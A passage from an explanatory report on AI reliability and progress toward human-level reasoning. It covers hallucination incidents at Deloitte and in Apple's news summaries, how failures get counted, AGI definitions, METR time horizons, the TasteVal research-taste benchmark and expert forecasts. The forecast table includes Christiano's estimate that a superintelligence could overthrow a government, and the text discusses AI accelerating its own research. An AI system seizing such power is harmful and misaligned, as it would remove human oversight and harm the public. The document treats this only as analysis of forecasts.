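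Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o. It did not publicly blame AI for the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is right, readers could no longer assume that someone had checked the report's evidence.

Apple's software condensed news notifications on users' phones and displayed the summaries under the name of the app that had sent them. Nobody at Apple or the news organisations could check a summary before it appeared. In December 2024, one summary of BBC alerts contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC's journalists had not written this.

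Further errors followed after the BBC complained. One summary named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. In January 2025, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, and later restored it with a warning that summaries could change the meaning of a headline.

These cases show what kinds of error occur, what harm they do and which checks were missing. The lawyers and consultants could have looked up their references before submitting them. A publisher whose alerts Apple summarised could only complain afterwards and had to rely on Apple to fix the problem.

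### Why failures can rise while error rates fall

None of these cases shows how often AI makes such mistakes. The number of recorded failures depends on three things:

recorded failures = outputs × error rate × share of errors recorded

Suppose that people use AI to write four times as many documents in the second year as in the first, and that better models halve the error rate:

| | First year | Second year |
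|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents with an error | 2% | 1% |
| Number with an error | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of errors recorded | 1% | 1% |
| Recorded failures | 200 | 400 |

Recorded failures double even though each document is half as likely to contain an error. The increase still matters to courts and regulators, because twice as many flawed documents circulate. If people also become more alert and record 2% of the errors in the second year, recorded failures rise to 800.

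Charlotin's count roughly tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but the error rate could have risen or fallen. Assuming the share of errors recorded stayed the same, the rate halved if the number of filings written with AI grew sixfold, and doubled if that number grew by only half. The database is also a poor guide to current models because a court may rule months after someone files a document, and Charlotin may add the decision even later.

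The asylum tool shows that people may report only a small share of errors, so the number of reports can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and Illingworth found that they did so seven times in four months. If the tool wrote 70,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the roughly 10,500 bad ones. Even if it wrote only 7,000, with the same rate of bad summaries, they reported fewer than one in 100.

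Records also differ in what counts as one failure. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) is a single entry in a database of AI incidents, but it covers an audit of 20 products. Charlotin's database may have an entry for one filing with one false citation, so adding such entries together would not give a meaningful total.

Regular checks of random samples would avoid most of these problems. The Home Office's evaluation recommended continuous monitoring after the rollout. If 22% of summaries fail now and a new model halves that rate, checking about 175 summaries before the change and 175 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The specialists have already checked more than that in four months, but for a useful comparison they would also need to select summaries at random and define failure the same way each time.

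## Forecasts and expert judgement on human-level reasoning

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The definition matters because a model can meet one published definition of human-level AI and fall well short of another.

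### What counts as human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its thinking. Marcus, a frequent sceptic on this subject, is a co-author. The test covers ten abilities from an established theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using tasks like those in human intelligence tests.

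| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing, but its hallucination rate on Vectara's newer articles was above 10%, so those marks don't mean that it summarises reliably. The definition covers made-up facts under memory retrieval, where neither model earned any of the 4 points for avoiding them.

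The total also depends on the weights. If only the first four abilities counted, GPT-5 would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can hide a serious gap. A model with 90 points and no long-term memory would resemble a person with amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. In August 2026, their website still showed no model newer than GPT-5.

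Google DeepMind's framework also has ten abilities, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each ability, testers would report the share of people the AI outperforms.

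An AI that scored below the human median on even one of the ten abilities would have a significant weakness. Few people would score above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but probably still well under half.

The framework has no results yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and say good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

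The two frameworks also treat the software around the model differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document searches as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. An agent that saves notes and searches them the next day might therefore pass a memory test under DeepMind's framework without having the kind of memory Hendrycks and colleagues look for.

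OpenAI's definition sets a different standard, based on economically valuable work. An AI could outperform people at most paid work despite poor hearing or slow reactions. An AI that matched a well-educated adult might still be unable to prepare a tax return, because most well-educated adults have never learned how. Hendrycks and colleagues add that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence, since a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

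### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures AI progress without needing a definition of intelligence. Its researchers estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then have an AI agent attempt the tasks. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time an expert needs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent works.

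In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply that b is about 0.53, which gives these lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
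|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | About 14 minutes |
| 99% | About 9 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the curve rather than measured. They suggest that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

If the agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is much shorter because length is only one source of difficulty. Agents complete some long tasks and fail some short ones, so the predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and only very short tasks reach 80%. The gap between the two horizons has also grown. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon became about 200 times as long, and the 80% horizon about 100 times.

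These estimates are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data as of October 6, 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR had last updated its page in May. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the method has no dependable figure for a model much stronger than Opus 4.6. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

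Extrapolation adds further uncertainty because the growth rate can change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Starting from 14.5 hours, two years of tenfold growth would give a horizon of 1,450 hours, or about 36 working weeks, while two years of threefold growth would give about 130 hours, or just over three working weeks.

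An agent with a time horizon of 36 weeks might still be unable to do an office job for that long. METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, where people have to work out what a colleague meant and remember what happened last month.

### Choosing the next experiment

Many forecasts depend on whether AI can take over AI research. That research involves both writing code and what researchers call taste, which includes choosing a problem, deciding which experiment to run and working out what the result means. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the last two of these skills on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model.

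The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the program, runs it and reports the results. This prevents a model from doing well just because it programs well. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

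The main score compares how much computing time a model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly due to the expert's pay.

The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', doubled about every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration. Both can be true if newer models find a good solution much sooner but then improve it only slightly.

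Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so this is not evidence that the models were less inventive than people on these tasks. The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

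TasteVal is therefore good evidence that a model can reason well about evidence when it has a clear goal and quick feedback, but it does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

### What forecasters expect

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change.

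Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and each improvement makes the next one faster. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback, gave another forecast in an interview that month (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

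Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has forecast when a model will almost meet that definition. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja | An AI scores at least 95 on the 2025 definition | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
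| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% (10% to 20% in his own words) |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year, if nothing slows progress | One in three |

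A median of 2040 means that Erdil considers full automation equally likely to come before or after that year. Full automation is a much higher standard than reasoning as well as people, so AI could reach human-level reasoning earlier without contradicting this forecast. Most of these forecasts come from guests on one podcast, who are not a random sample of experts.

Surveys include more people but go out of date sooner. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the years were 2037 and 2116.

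An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers answered from a general impression, which the wording of the question could change. The gap is also a reason not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate.

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so a respondent could hold this view and still expect a new approach to produce AGI soon. Both surveys predate AI's major mathematical results of 2026.

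### The case that human-level reasoning is near

The strongest argument that human-level reasoning will arrive soon is that AI has recently progressed quickly and is doing a growing share of AI research. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

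Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. A researcher can try many combinations of known ideas and measure which one trains a better model, without a new theory. The improvements could then help with other work. This happened with reasoning models, which developers first refined on school mathematics and simple programming.

Erdil replies that the evidence doesn't show how long such a feedback loop would last. If computing power stays fixed, AI may find the easy improvements and then slow down. Patel's scenario also requires a much larger acceleration than METR found. He imagines as much progress in one year as in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, so AI research would have to go about six times as fast as its average over that period.

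Patel also quotes an objection from Cindy Wu in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Wu argues that before anyone can improve a score, someone must define one that captures what they want, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

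In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tested this objection on four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. The experts it was compared with knew the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people who didn't.

### The case that it is further off

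Current models don't learn on the job as people do. An employee who hears in March that a client wants invoices in euros will usually remember in April. A model has to be given the instruction again in its context, or it needs software that saves the instruction and retrieves it when needed. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such workarounds will be enough for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

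Kokotajlo expects weaknesses of this kind to disappear quickly once AI automates AI research. That is possible, but only if automated researchers can solve the problem before they have the missing ability themselves. Khoja claims, more modestly, that ordinary research will be enough. No one has tested either claim directly yet.

Much of what an employee knows is also unwritten. Companies can document their rules, and the hints in AutomationBench show how much this could help. But people often don't realise that a rule is unwritten until a newcomer breaks it.

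The third difficulty is work without checkable answers. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* considers it possible that AI will fail to overcome this and remain a tool, though a much better one. Tests of research judgement give some support to this concern:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions.
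- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests partly measure agreement with people. LabBench bases its criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different experiment that would have worked just as well. Experts also disagree about such choices. When Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals, it estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the experiments, and the best model did better than the experts on that test. But this is possible only because TasteVal's tasks have a measurable result, which much office work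 lacks.

### From routine failures to poor reasoning

A system that can't reliably update a table isn't necessarily far from reasoning like a person, though sceptics often argue that it must be. It depends on why the system failed. Small models passed most AutomationBench tasks once they had hints about what to look for. In LabBench, one-sentence hints similarly showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge.

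However, a hint can supply part of the reasoning. In the Meridian task, a good employee might think to check the parent company for urgent support cases. If an agent checks only after someone suggests doing so, it has not shown that it would have made that inference on its own.

Poor memory can also cause failures. Someone with severe amnesia might analyse a contract well while it is in front of them but be unable to keep a job as a contract manager. Their trouble at work would be only weak evidence about how well they reason.

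Failures on routine tasks are stronger evidence about a model's reasoning when the model has all the information it needs. In FinED-Bench, for example, GPT-5 had the whole document and still missed half the planted errors. Students also missed many, and newer models would probably do better.

If human-level reasoning means matching a competent person across the full range of thinking tasks, the remaining failures are good evidence that models have not reached it. But they are weak evidence that reaching it will take decades, since the best published score on AutomationBench roughly quadrupled in five months of 2026.

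### From famous problems to office jobs

Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can solve a famous mathematical problem can usually learn to process invoices. Knowing this about people can mislead us about AI systems, whose abilities can be much more uneven. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

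An office job, unlike a mathematical problem, may involve working out what the problem is as well as solving it. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions even within mathematics.

Patel says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He argues that skill at well-defined problems will speed up AI research, which will then produce models that can do the other jobs. Mathematical results support the first step of that argument, but they don't show that today's models can already do those jobs. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which is direct evidence that today's models often can't.

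An employer therefore has to test a system on the job it will do. Burnell and colleagues give the same advice about their own framework. Tests of thinking ability can help explain why a system fails, but they can't replace a trial with the company's own documents, records and rules.
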